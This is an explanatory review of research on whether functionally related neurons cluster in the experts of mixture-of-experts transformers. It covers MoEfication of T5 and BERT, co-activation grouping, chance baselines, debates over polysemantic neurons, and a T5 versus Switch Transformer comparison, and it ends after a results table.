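# Do neurons with a shared function concentrate in a few experts? Evidence from mixture-of-experts transformers

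## Neurons, experts and what it means for a function to be concentrated

A mixture-of-experts language model divides some of its layers into separate blocks, called experts, and runs only a few of them for each token (a word or a piece of a word). Like nearly all current language models, it is a transformer, a stack of attention layers, which carry information between positions in the text, and feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. The experts replace a feed-forward layer. This design is used mainly to save computation, because the model can hold a very large number of parameters but use only a small part of them on each token, between 2 and 15 percent in the work cited in *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026).

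An expert is a group of neurons, the small computing units of a feed-forward layer. The design does not guarantee that experts divide the work by subject, with one for medicine and another for code, although the name suggests it. The question is whether neurons that do related work, such as telling two senses of a word apart, recalling a certain kind of fact, or processing computer code, are concentrated in the same few experts or scattered across all of them.

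The answer matters most for interpretability, the study of what the parts of a trained network compute. *A Closer Look into Mixture-of-Experts in Large Language Models* (Lo, Huang and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 expert layers for the open model DeepSeekMoE, each with 64 selectable experts of 1,408 neurons, which makes about 2.4 million neurons but only 1,728 experts. If experts group neurons by function, a researcher can interpret the model one expert at a time. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) proposes this approach, partly because the usual alternative takes a lot of compute. It requires training a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to break a layer's activity into recognisable features. If experts do not group neurons by function, a label such as "the medical expert" describes only a small part of what that expert does, and deleting the expert to remove one ability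 will damage others.

### The feed-forward layer as a sum over neurons

A feed-forward layer receives a vector x, the model's current representation of one token, and returns another vector. In the older form it does this with two matrices. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, take the layer apart into its neurons by writing it, without bias terms, as

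FFN(x) = Σᵢ σ(uᵢ · x) vᵢ

Here uᵢ is a row of the first matrix and holds the input weights of neuron i. The product uᵢ · x is a number that measures how well the token matches those weights. The function σ turns that number into the neuron's activation. A common choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. The neuron then multiplies vᵢ, a column of the second matrix, by its activation and adds the result to the output. A neuron can therefore add only multiples of vᵢ to the output, no matter how many inputs activate it.

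Most current models use a gated form with three matrices, in which each neuron has two rows of input weights:

hᵢ(x) = SiLU(gᵢ · x) × (uᵢ · x)

FFN(x) = Σᵢ hᵢ(x) vᵢ

SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU. It passes large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones towards zero. The factor gᵢ · x acts as a gate that turns the neuron on or off, while uᵢ · x sets the size and sign of what passes through. Unlike a ReLU neuron, a gated neuron can either add or subtract its output vector, so it may have one function when its activation is positive and another when it is negative. Its activation is also almost never exactly zero, so researchers have to choose a cut-off for counting it as "active" on a token, whereas in a ReLU layer they can use zero.

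An expert is a feed-forward layer of this kind, usually a narrower one. The router is the small network that chooses among the experts, typically a single matrix with one row for each. It multiplies every row with x to get a score per expert, a softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the model keeps the few experts with the highest weights. Mixtral 8x7B, a model from the company Mistral, runs 2 of 8 experts in each layer. DeepSeekMoE runs 6 of 64, plus two shared experts that process every token. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, write the output of the selectable experts as a double sum:

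y(x) = Σₑ pₑ(x) Σᵢ hₑᵢ(x) vₑᵢ

The routing weight pₑ(x) is zero for every expert the router doesn't select, and the model skips the computation of those experts. Without pₑ(x), the layer's output would be a single sum over neurons, as in an ordinary layer. Neurons belong to the same expert if they share this factor, which means the router switches them on or off together and scales them by the same amount. A neuron's contribution on a given token depends on its expert's routing weight, its own activation and the length of its output vector. A strongly activated neuron can therefore add very little if its expert has a small routing weight.

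### Three origins of experts

Researchers have looked for functional grouping in three kinds of model, which differ in how their experts were formed, and the same result means something different in each kind.

A dense model uses all its neurons for every token. To get a post-partitioned model, a researcher takes a trained dense model and divides the neurons of each layer into groups, as the 2021 method MoEfication does. Because the layer sums over its neurons, shuffling them along with their input and output weights does not change its output. A neuron's position in the matrix therefore carries no information about which neurons belong together, and the researcher has to find the groups. The number of ways to split 3,072 neurons into 16 equal groups has more than 3,600 digits. Zhang and colleagues, who applied MoEfication to the dense model T5, used it only to label neurons. They changed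 no parameters and still summed over all neurons, so their grouped T5 is identical to the original. Such an experiment can show that a dense layer can be divided by function, but not that the model uses the division. There is also some risk of circularity, since a method that groups neurons because they are active on the same inputs will tend to put neurons with similar functions together almost by construction.

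In a pre-partitioned model, the experts and the router exist from the first training step, so the grouping determines which tokens each neuron processes. It also determines which tokens the neuron learns from, since an expert that does not run on a token gets no learning signal from it. If the router happens to send mostly code to an expert early on, the neurons in that expert will learn mostly from code. Moving a neuron to another expert would change the model, because the neuron would then run alongside different neurons and on different tokens. Without correction, the router tends to send most tokens to a few experts during training, so developers commonly add a penalty for uneven use. Lasy and colleagues point out that when a training batch contains text on only a few subjects, even use forces the router to spread each subject over many experts. This pressure works against having one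 expert per subject.

An upcycled model is built by copying a trained dense layer into every expert, then training the copies further along with a router. At the start, each neuron has an identical copy in every other expert, so no function is more common in one expert than in another. Any concentration must come from differences that develop between the copies during the further training.

Mixtral may be a model of this kind. Its developers have not disclosed how they trained it, but Lo and colleagues compared its weights with those of Mistral 7B, a dense model from the same company with layers of the same size. The weights of two Mixtral experts mostly had a cosine similarity of 0.2 to 0.4, while those of an expert and the Mistral layer had a similarity of about 0.6. (A cosine similarity of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means no relation.) If the experts began as copies of the Mistral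 layer and drifted in unrelated directions until each had a similarity of 0.6 to it, their similarity to each other would be 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, which is within the observed range. Lo and colleagues also reordered the neurons of one expert to match those of another as closely as possible. In Mixtral the best order was close to the existing one, with a rank correlation of 0.75, so neuron 500 of one expert still tends to correspond to neuron 500 of another. In DeepSeekMoE and Grok-1, both trained from scratch, the weight similarities and rank correlations were close to zero. This is good circumstantial evidence that Mixtral's experts began as copies, though Lo and colleagues only suggest a special training scheme.

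However, different weights do not necessarily mean different functions. Grok-1's experts gave similar outputs on a short test sentence even though their weights had almost nothing in common.

### Four claims that are easy to confuse

The statement that "experts are specialised" can stand for any of four claims:

1. Specialisation: a neuron has one main function.
2. Concentration: the neurons with that function sit in few experts.
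3. Exclusivity: an expert has only that function.
4. Reliance: the model needs that expert for the function.

To measure specialisation, Zhang and colleagues broke three broad functions (word meaning, factual knowledge and language tasks) into 576 sub-functions, each a narrow yes-or-no test. One test might separate sentences in which "bank" means a company from those in which it means the side of a river. They then measured each neuron's predictivity for a sub-function, which is how well its activation alone separates the positive examples from the negative ones. This measure is correlational. A neuron can also do well on several tests, and Zhang and colleagues found some that were good at both knowledge and task sub-functions.

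Measuring concentration means counting how many of the top-ranked neurons for a function are in each expert. A high count is ambiguous when one expert runs more often than the rest or receives larger weights, because its neurons may then rank near the top for code, medicine and Chinese text alike. Zhou and colleagues therefore divide a domain's share of the specialised neurons in an expert by that domain's share of the whole pool. This ratio is the enrichment. An expert's shares add up to one, so it cannot be enriched for every domain at once, and heavy use alone cannot produce enrichment.

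Strong enrichment for a function does not show that an expert is exclusive to it. An expert can hold most of the neurons for one function even if most of its own neurons serve other functions. Lasy and colleagues think this is the normal case. In their account, an expert handles a collection of narrow, unrelated features, because features that rarely occur together can share neurons without interfering with each other.

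Showing that a function relies on an expert requires intervening on the expert, by switching it off or adding noise to it, and checking whether the function suffers. The result can differ from all the measures above. If two experts hold near-copies of the same neurons, as they might in a lightly trained upcycled model, removing one of them may do little harm. And if removing an expert hurts performance on medical questions, that is little evidence of a specific role in medicine until someone has checked that performance on code and mathematics falls less.

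Many of the experiments on current models use a domain, such as code or medicine, as a stand-in for a function, but the two can differ. Herbst and colleagues describe an expert that may respond only to LaTeX, the typesetting language of mathematics, but whose function is better described as closing brackets. Its domain is mathematics or science, though it might have more in common functionally with an expert that closes brackets in code.

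### Concentration against chance

Some clustering will occur by luck, so any claim of concentration needs a baseline. Take a layer of 3,072 neurons in 16 experts of 192, and rank all the neurons by their predictivity for one sub-function. The top 1 percent is 31 neurons. If these 31 fell at random, each expert would receive 31/16, or about 1.9 on average. The actual counts would vary around that figure, and the binomial distribution gives the odds for any one expert:

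| Top neurons in one expert | Probability of at least that many by chance |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.042 |
| 6 | 0.011 |
| 7 | 0.0026 |
| 8 | 0.0005 |

(The binomial treats the 31 placements as independent. The exact calculation, which allows for an expert filling up, gives about 0.0024 for seven and the same 0.0005 for eight.)

With a threshold of 0.001, an expert needs at least eight neurons to pass. The threshold is strict for a single expert because many experts are tested at once, 192 of them in a model with twelve such layers. Requiring only seven neurons would let one expert through by chance in every two models, while requiring eight lets through about one in every ten models.

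An expert that passes the test is a functional expert, meaning that it holds significantly more of the specialised neurons than chance predicts. This expert holds eight of the 31 best neurons for the sub-function, against an expected 1.9, which is an enrichment of about 4.1. The other 23 are elsewhere in the layer, and 184 of the expert's own 192 neurons are not among the best for this sub-function. A result can therefore be far beyond chance even when the layer is far from having each expert dedicated to one function.

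The example simplifies the first full statistical test, by Zhang and colleagues, who added up the counts over all the sub-functions of a function before applying the threshold. This makes the test more sensitive, but it also makes the assumption of independence less plausible. A neuron that separates the senses of one word well will often do so for other words, so if an expert receives a few such neurons by chance, they add to its total repeatedly. A meaningless grouping can then pass the test more often than the formula predicts. A sound experiment therefore needs both the probability from the formula and a random partition, in which the same neurons are randomly assigned to equal-sized groups and the same test is applied.

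### The neuron as a disputed unit

Counting neurons by function assumes that individual neurons have functions. For several years, most interpretability researchers doubted this. Anthropic (2023) stated the standard view that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts. A common example is a neuron in an image model that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, so the features overlap and each neuron helps represent several of them.

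Two reviews, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), note that polysemantic neurons are weak evidence for that explanation. Suppose two neurons represent two features, one each. Rotating the pair of features by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features, even though there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) goes further and expects superposition in the stream of vectors that passes between layers but not in the feed-forward neurons, partly because having it everywhere would create too much interference.

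In 2026 several groups reported that neurons are cleaner than the standard view holds. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons are as sparse a basis for tracing a model's computations as the features of sparse autoencoders. In October, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata (2026) of the interpretability company Goodfire counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of poles in the dense model Qwen3-32B have one main job and another 7 percent or so have two related jobs. Cammarata attributes much of the remaining mixture to neurons' jobs expanding during training. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata says the percentages are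 preliminary and depend on how many weak activations one counts and what one accepts as a single job.

Part of the disagreement is about whether to define a neuron by the inputs that activate it or by its effect on the output. Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied the effect on the output in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic in November. One neuron in the dense model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct pushes the model towards the word "John" both for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for a question about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic if judged by its inputs, but it has the same effect on the output in both cases. Across the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. This doesn't show that each neuron has only one concept, since a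 neuron could still contribute different concepts on different occasions.

The closest evidence for mixture-of-experts models comes from *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion to Cammarata's essay on the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Setting the weakest 92.2 percent of expert-neuron activations to zero on each pass raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 percent. Most neurons had a single use, or one whose effects far outweighed those of the others, though some were genuinely polysemantic.

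*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply by the group inneratom-ai (2026), applied the same error budget to 23 open models. Larger dense models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 per token in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. Explaining a single prediction in a large model may still involve a great many neurons, even if each one is clean.

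The reply also reports that expert neurons looked unusually selective when the group measured them only on the tokens that the router sends them. In two mixture-of-experts models, the group then sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore came from how the tokens were sorted, since a neuron that receives only LaTeX, for example, has few chances to respond to anything else. The group has not yet run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is. The finding of Herbst and colleagues that expert neurons are less polysemantic than neurons in dense models is open to the same doubt, because they too tested each expert only on the tokens routed to it.

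## MoEfication: splitting T5 and BERT into experts after training

The post-partitioned approach goes back to Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *MoEfication*. They wanted to run trained transformers with less compute and to find out whether a feed-forward layer has functional parts, as a brain does. Most of their experiments use T5, a text-to-text model from Google. Its feed-forward layers use ReLU, so an inactive neuron adds nothing to the layer's output.

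Very few neurons in T5 are active at a time. In a T5-Large model fine-tuned on a task (trained a little further on examples of it), 90 percent of the input token vectors each activated less than 5 percent of the neurons. Before fine-tuning, larger models had a smaller share of active neurons, averaging 4.2 percent in the smallest T5 and 1.5 percent in the largest.

Li, You and colleagues (2022), in *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, confirmed this by training T5-Base from scratch. About half of the neurons were active at the start of training, as expected from random weights, and 2.7 percent were active at the end. In the first layer of a trained T5, a few neurons were active on around half of the tokens, about 93.5 percent were active on less than a tenth of them, and none was permanently silent. This rules out the explanation that a few neurons are always on and the rest are dead.

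In principle, a model could skip almost the whole layer on each token without changing its output. But this requires predicting which neurons to skip, and hardware handles blocks of neurons much more efficiently than scattered ones. MoEfication therefore aims to group neurons that are active together into the same expert, so that a few experts cover most of the active neurons on any token.

### Building the experts

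Zhang and colleagues gave every expert 32 neurons, so the 4,096 neurons in a T5-Large layer make 128 experts. They built the experts in two ways.

One way to split the neurons into experts uses only the weights, and assumes that two neurons with similar input weights will be active on similar tokens. Zhang and colleagues grouped the input-weight vectors with balanced k-means. Ordinary k-means assigns each vector to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats. The balanced version also requires the groups to be the same size.

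The other way measures co-activation directly. Zhang and colleagues ran the model on the task's training examples and built a graph with one node per neuron. The weight of the edge between neurons n and m is

w(n, m) = Σₓ hₙ(x) hₘ(x)

where the sum covers only the inputs x on which both neurons are active. A standard partitioning algorithm then divides the graph so that as little edge weight as possible runs between groups. It first merges strongly connected neurons into larger nodes, then splits this smaller graph in two again and again, and finally undoes the merging while swapping neurons that would fit better elsewhere. The pieces don't come out exactly equal, so the published source code for *MoEfication* evens out their sizes at the end.

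A layer with four neurons and two experts is enough to show both methods. Suppose the token vectors have two entries and the model sees three inputs:

| Neuron | Input weights | Activation on (1, 0) | Activation on (−1, 1) | Activation on (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | (−2, 1) | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | (3, 1) | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | (−1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The weights of neurons 1 and 3 are close together, as are those of neurons 2 and 4, so k-means makes each pair an expert. In the co-activation graph, the edge between neurons 1 and 3 has weight 2 × 3 = 6, the edge between 2 and 4 has weight 3 × 1 = 3, and the edge between 2 and 3 has weight 1 × 1 = 1. Splitting the layer into {1, 3} and {2, 4} cuts only the last edge, for a total weight of 1, while the other two ways of pairing the neurons cut totals of 9 and 10. Both methods give the same split here, but they can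 differ on a real layer.

On the input (1, 0), all the active neurons are in the expert {1, 3}, so the model can skip {2, 4} without changing the output. If the experts were {1, 2} and {3, 4} instead, each would contain one active neuron, and running only one of them would lose part of the output. The split into {1, 3} and {2, 4} has the same problem on (0, 1), where each expert has one active neuron. So the converted model only approximates the original unless it runs every expert.

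### Choosing which experts to run

The converted layer also needs a way to score its experts on each token. The ideal score is the sum of an expert's positive activations, but calculating it requires running the whole layer, which saves no computation. Zhang and colleagues used it as a benchmark. Their practical score that takes the least computation compares the token with the average input weights of an expert's neurons. They also trained a router for each feed-forward layer to predict every expert's activity from the token. As a baseline, they represented each expert by the weights of one of its neurons, picked at random.

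With co-activation groups and a trained router, the converted models kept over 95 percent of their performance while using 10 to 30 percent of the feed-forward parameters. The largest T5 kept about 98 percent on two of the three main tasks with 10 percent of its neurons, while the smallest needed 30 to 40 percent for the same result. T5-Large lost an average of 1.5 points across ten datasets when using 20 percent of its neurons. Fine-tuning the output weights afterwards reduced this drop to 0.3 points.

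### How much the grouping matters

None of this shows that the groups themselves matter. To test that, Zhang and colleagues converted T5-Large with each kind of group, including random ones, and ran 20 percent of the neurons on three tasks. In SST-2, the model classifies a sentence from a film review as positive or negative. In MNLI, it decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. RACE is a multiple-choice reading test. The original model scores 96.2, 89.5 and 81.3 on these tasks. The table gives the scores after conversion, in the same order.

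| How the experts are scored | Random groups | Weight clusters | Co-activation groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random neuron's weights | 65.9 / 36.3 / 29.2 | 70.6 / 36.4 / 41.8 | 85.3 / 68.5 / 54.7 |
| Average weights | 90.3 / 75.9 / 56.7 | 86.7 / 66.3 / 63.6 | 92.2 / 81.4 / 71.0 |
| Trained router | 94.1 / 84.1 / 75.0 | 95.9 / 87.5 / 78.7 | 95.4 / 87.5 / 79.0 |
| True activations | 95.9 / 87.3 / 80.0 | 95.5 / 88.8 / 80.9 | 96.3 / 89.1 / 80.8 |

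Grouping neurons by co-activation clearly helps. With a trained router, models with random groups score 2.1, 5.4 and 6.3 points below the original model on the three tasks. Models with co-activation groups score 0.8, 2.0 and 2.3 points below it, so the loss is a little over 60 percent smaller on every task. But models with random groups still recover 92 to 98 percent of the original scores, or 89 to 95 percent of the part above guessing. A model that had lost most of its useful neurons could not do this, so the high scores of converted models alone are not evidence that the experts follow any natural division of the layer.

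The reason is probably that 20 percent is a generous budget. On SST-2, on average 2.5 percent of T5-Large's neurons are active, or about 102 per layer. A perfect grouping could fit them into four experts, while the model can run about 26. If the 102 neurons were scattered at random over the 128 experts, some experts would hold two, three or four of them, and the best 26 would hold around 57, more than half. Their share of the total activation would be even higher, because the ideal score is higher for experts with strongly active neurons. A budget of 5 percent would have tested the grouping harder, but the comparison covers only one budget and one model.

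The advantage of co-activation groups over random groups also depends on how the experts are scored. It is only 0.4, 1.8 and 0.8 points with true activations, but 1.3, 3.4 and 4.0 points with a trained router. Much of the benefit thus seems to come from co-activation groups being easier to predict. This is plausible because the total activity of 32 unrelated neurons is hard to guess from the token. The baseline with one random neuron supports the same explanation. With random groups, its scores on MNLI and RACE drop nearly to guessing, because one neuron's activity is almost useless for predicting the other 31. It is quite informative in a co-activation group, which suggests that these neurons do tend to be active together, and not only on the examples used to build the graph.

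The evidence for weight clusters is weaker. When experts are scored by their average weights, weight clusters do worse than random groups on SST-2 and MNLI. With a trained router, they match the co-activation groups, and their half-point lead on SST-2 is only about four of the 872 test sentences. The comparison also uses only one set of random groups, which takes the neurons in the order the model stores them. This is a fair random draw, but it doesn't show how much the result would vary across draws.

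### General and input-specific experts

Zhang and colleagues also measured how often the converted model uses each expert. They ran T5-Small on SST-2 with 64 experts per layer, 20 percent of them active at a time, and counted how often each was selected in the encoder, the half of T5 that reads the text. Some experts ran on more than 80 percent of inputs and others on less than 10 percent, whereas even use would have put every expert at 20 percent.

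Zhang and colleagues then sampled 10,000 inputs for each expert in the last encoder layer and measured how similar these were to each other and to the inputs of other experts. For the most used experts, the two similarities were about the same. For the least used experts, the inputs were much more similar to each other than to the inputs of other experts. They concluded that there are general experts, which work on most inputs, and input-specific experts, which may serve particular domains or tasks.

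The first half of this is well supported, but part of the contrast follows almost automatically from how often each expert runs. An expert that runs on 80 percent of inputs will have inputs about as varied as the whole dataset, whatever its neurons do. A rarely used expert receives token vectors from a small region of the space, and those tend to be similar. The link to domains is a guess, because SST-2 contains only sentences from film reviews. The clusters could just as well consist of punctuation marks or sentence endings.

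Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2024) give better evidence, in *Breaking ReLU Barrier*, that expert use can follow a recognisable property of the text. They converted mBERT, a multilingual version of Google's model BERT, and recorded how often it selected each expert in each of 103 languages. When they plotted these frequencies, related languages such as the Turkic ones lay close together in every layer. They acknowledge that they judged this by eye, and related languages also share many word pieces, which might explain the closeness.

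General experts may be just groups of highly active neurons. *ReLU² Wins* (2024) reports that in the lower layers of a language model with about 6 billion parameters, the most active 20 percent of neurons account for more than 80 percent of the activity, although models with 1 billion parameters showed no such concentration. If a partition puts many highly active neurons into one expert, the model will select that expert on most inputs.

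### From firing together to sharing a function

Zhang and colleagues found that neurons have patterns of joint activity, and that the model loses less performance from skipping most of a layer when neurons are grouped by these patterns. They took this as verification that pre-trained transformers learn functional partitions, but it doesn't establish whether neurons that are active together share a function.

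Sparse activation alone is weak evidence that a network has functional parts, because it also appears when there is nothing meaningful to learn. Li and colleagues trained an image transformer on pictures with random labels, and on pictures made of random pixels. In both cases, fewer than 10 percent of the neurons in every layer were active after training. They also proved, for a simplified network with random output weights, that lowering a positive activation reduces the error on average, whatever the correct answers are. Sparsity may therefore come from the way training works rather than from neurons specialising in different functions.

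The edge weight is also flawed because it confounds how related two neurons are with how often they are active. Two unrelated neurons that are each active on half of all tokens will coincide on a quarter of tokens by chance, while two neurons that are active on exactly the same 1 percent of tokens coincide on only that 1 percent. If all activations are equally strong, the unrelated pair gets an edge 25 times as heavy. A partition that avoids cutting heavy edges will therefore tend to group frequently active neurons together, which may be how some of the general experts arise.

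*LLM in a flash* (2023), a work on running language models from a device's flash memory, ran into this problem. It tried to speed up loading by storing each neuron next to the one most often active with it. This failed because the same few very active neurons were the top partner of almost every other neuron. A measure such as correlation is less affected because it compares how often two neurons are active together with what their individual rates would predict.

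Both grouping methods also ignore the output vectors, so they can group neurons wrongly if a neuron's function is its effect on the output. They would group two neurons that are active on the same tokens even if one makes a word more likely and the other less likely. They would also separate two neurons that promote the same word in different contexts, because these are never active together.

In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) found some evidence for the inference in image classifiers. They grouped neurons by the weights connecting them or by the correlation of their activations, and compared each group with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. Neurons in the real groups more often responded to a common image feature, but they were not reliably more consistent in which class of object they responded to. Removing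 a real group was also unusually likely to do serious damage, though the average damage was not always greater than for random groups. So neurons that are active together do tend to have something in common, but it may not be a category that people would think of first.

*Unlocking Emergent Modularity in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Huang and Fu, 2023) split one or two layers of BERT-Large into 64 weight clusters and ran only a quarter or half of them on each token during fine-tuning. The average score on eight tasks rose from 84.35 to 85.09. In a related comparison, the average with random groups was 0.11 below that of ordinary fine-tuning. Unlike in T5-Large, random groups did not provide most of the benefit, though the differences are small.

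Qiu and colleagues also found that some experts were active on all eight tasks and others only on some. One expert was active on QQP and MNLI but hardly at all on MRPC and RTE. This is odd if experts specialize by function, because QQP and MRPC both involve judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, while MNLI and RTE both involve judging whether one sentence follows from another. Something else about the texts probably explains when that expert is active.

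None of these experiments compares the experts with a list of functions fixed in advance. Zhang and colleagues made that comparison for T5 in 2023, using the 576 sub-functions.

### ReLU and the adaptation of BERT

MoEfication relies on exact zeros, so it does not directly apply to models with other activation functions. BERT uses GeLU, which is smooth like SiLU, so skipping a neuron almost always introduces a small error, and thousands of these errors can add up.

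Zhang and colleagues got around this by replacing GeLU with ReLU in a trained BERT-Large and continuing its training on Wikipedia and books. The error was close to its old level after 400 steps, compared with about 10,000 steps for the original pre-training. The adapted model scored 93.1 on SST-2 and 84.8 on MNLI, against 93.5 and 85.2 for the original. It was also sparse, with more than 80 percent of inputs activating less than 10 percent of the neurons. To recover 97 percent of its performance, it needed 30 to 40 percent of its neurons, somewhat more than T5 did. These results are for a modified BERT, and the extra training may have changed which neurons are active together.

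Lee and colleagues tried the original method without this adaptation, and it did much worse. The 2.7-billion-parameter model Phi-2's score on a set of language-understanding tasks fell from 0.641 to 0.570, even though the model still ran 85 percent of its feed-forward parameters. The score of SantaCoder, a code-writing model, fell from 17.8 to 8.4 percent on Java problems.

To fix this, they replaced each skipped neuron's activation with its average over a sample of text. A skipped expert then contributes a fixed vector, which the model can compute once and store. The change raised Phi-2 to 0.632 and SantaCoder to 13.8 percent. Since the fix only fills in averages, most of Phi-2's loss must have come from treating small activations as zero, not from a lack of structure among its neurons.

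With the averages in place, the choice of experts mattered little when most of the feed-forward parameters still ran. Lee and colleagues ran 75 percent of mBERT's feed-forward parameters and tested how well it found names in text. The full model scored 87.3, compared with 86.5 when experts were selected for each token and 85.7 when the same randomly chosen experts ran on every token. As with the random groups in T5-Large, a high score after conversion is weak evidence that the experts match functions.

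Later conversion methods extend the approach to gated layers. For example, *Exploiting Activation Sparsity with Dense to Dynamic-k Mixture-of-Experts Conversion* (2023) clusters the gate weights, and *ExpertWeaver* (2026) clusters the neurons' activation patterns.

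## T5 and Switch Transformer: the direct comparison

In 2023, Zhang and colleagues tested whether groups of neurons in T5, called experts, match functions chosen in advance. They scored every neuron on each function and counted how many of the highest-scoring neurons each expert contained. They did the same for Switch Transformer, so their study directly compares a model whose neurons were grouped after training with one that had experts from the start.

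### The two models

In *Switch Transformers*, Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021) describe the pre-partitioned model, Switch Transformer, which they built at Google by replacing every other feed-forward layer in the T5 design with a layer of experts. Its router sends each token to just one expert, though earlier researchers had thought a router needs to compare at least two experts to learn.

To keep the experts evenly used, Fedus and colleagues added a penalty to the training error:

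penalty = 0.01 × N × Σₑ fₑ Pₑ

Here N is the number of experts, fₑ is the fraction of tokens in a batch that go to expert e, and Pₑ is the average probability that the router gives to that expert. With 16 experts, the penalty is 0.01 if the router uses them evenly and 0.16 if it assigns every token to one expert with probability 1. Each expert can also process only a limited number of tokens per batch. Tokens over the limit skip the layer, but typically less than 1 percent of tokens did. Switch's experts therefore had to share the tokens fairly evenly.

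Zhang and colleagues used the version of Switch with 16 experts per layer to save computation, and split each T5 layer into 16 experts as well. They scored only the encoder because none of their tests involves generating text. Their figures are consistent with T5-Base, whose encoder has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons, so each expert in the split model would have 192 neurons.

A Switch expert is much larger, because it is a complete feed-forward layer. *Redundancy Meets Synergy* (2026) reports 3,072 neurons per expert for the versions with 32 and 64 experts, and the version with 16 presumably has the same. If so, one layer of that version has 49,152 neurons in its experts, 16 times as many as a T5 layer.

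### Scoring neurons on 576 tests

The semantic function covers word meaning and has 529 sub-functions. Each covers two senses of one word, with 100 sentences per sense from OneSec, a dataset of sentences with word senses labeled using Wikipedia.

The knowledge function has 39 sub-functions, one for each type of relation, such as that between a country and its capital. Zhang and colleagues took true statements from Wikidata and made false ones by randomly replacing one of the two related things. Each relation has 400 statements.

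The task function has only 8 sub-functions, including judging whether a film review is positive and whether a sentence is grammatical. They come from seven datasets in GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tests. One of the datasets, MNLI, has three possible answers, so it provides two yes-or-no sub-functions.

A neuron has a separate activation for every token, and its score for a sentence is the highest of these. To measure the neuron's predictivity, Zhang and colleagues ranked the sentences from highest to lowest score and calculated the average precision. At each positive example in the list, they took the share of sentences so far that were positive, then averaged these shares. If a neuron ranks four sentences in the order positive, negative, positive, negative, the shares are 1/1 and 2/3, so the average precision is 0.83. Since a neuron may respond to the negative examples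 instead, they repeated the calculation with the signs of the activations reversed and kept the better result. Predictivity is about 0.5 for a useless neuron and 1 for a perfect one.

High predictivity shows that a neuron carries information relevant to a test, but not that it performs the function the test is named after. A neuron that responds to the word "loan" can separate the financial sense of "bank" from the riverside sense without responding to "bank", because the test counts only the neuron's strongest activation in the sentence. A neuron might also detect false statements without storing the facts, because the two names in a false statement rarely occur together.

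For each sub-function, the neurons with the top 1 percent of scores in a layer count as specialised. Because even a layer with random weights has a top 1 percent, Zhang and colleagues checked that the top neurons in the trained models score clearly higher than those in untrained models. They also measured how much the top 1 percent overlaps between sub-functions. The overlap was around 1 percent in untrained models, as expected by chance, but higher in trained models, especially between sub-functions of the same function, so some neurons serve several related sub-functions.

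### Counting functional experts

To find functional experts, Zhang and colleagues summed each expert's counts of specialised neurons across a function's sub-functions to get a total, rₑ. If the neurons fell into experts at random, each count would follow a hypergeometric distribution. The researchers found no general formula for the distribution of the sum, so they approximated it with a binomial distribution and required a probability below 0.001.

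They reported two numbers for each function:

proportion = functional experts / all experts

degree = (rₑ / n) / (M × k / N)

In the second formula, n is the number of neurons in an expert, M is the number of sub-functions, k is the number of specialised neurons per sub-function, and N is the number of neurons in the layer. The formula gives the enrichment of one expert. Zhang and colleagues averaged this value over the functional experts to get what they called the modularization degree.

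For example, a T5 layer has 31 specialised neurons for each of the 8 task sub-functions, or 248 in total if a neuron counts once for every sub-function it serves. An expert has 15.5 of them on average. An expert with 51 has an enrichment of 51/15.5 = 3.3 and easily passes the test.

The next table gives the proportion of functional experts, followed by the degree.

| Model | Weights | Grouping | Semantic | Knowledge | Task |
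|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | Untrained | Random | 0.2% / 0.04 | 0.1% / 0.02 | 0.1% / 0.02 |
| Switch | Trained | Random | 22.6% / 1.04 | 5.2% / 0.65 | 0.3% / 0.07 |
| Switch | Trained | Its own experts | 35.4% / 1.49 | 26.0% / 1.56 | 21.9% / 1.60 |
| T5 | Untrained | Random | 1.6% / 0.26 | 0.1% / 0.03 | 0.1% / 0.02 |
| T5 | Trained | Random | 25.2% / 1.20 | 6.1% / 1.03 | 0.7% / 0.22 |
| T5 | Trained | MoEfication | 33.8% / 2.00 | 21.4% / 2.69 | 12.0% / 3.28 |

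For tasks, 21 of the 96 real experts in Switch's six expert layers pass (21.9 percent), as do 23 of the 192 in T5's twelve layers (12.0 percent). With random groups, less than 1 percent pass in either model.

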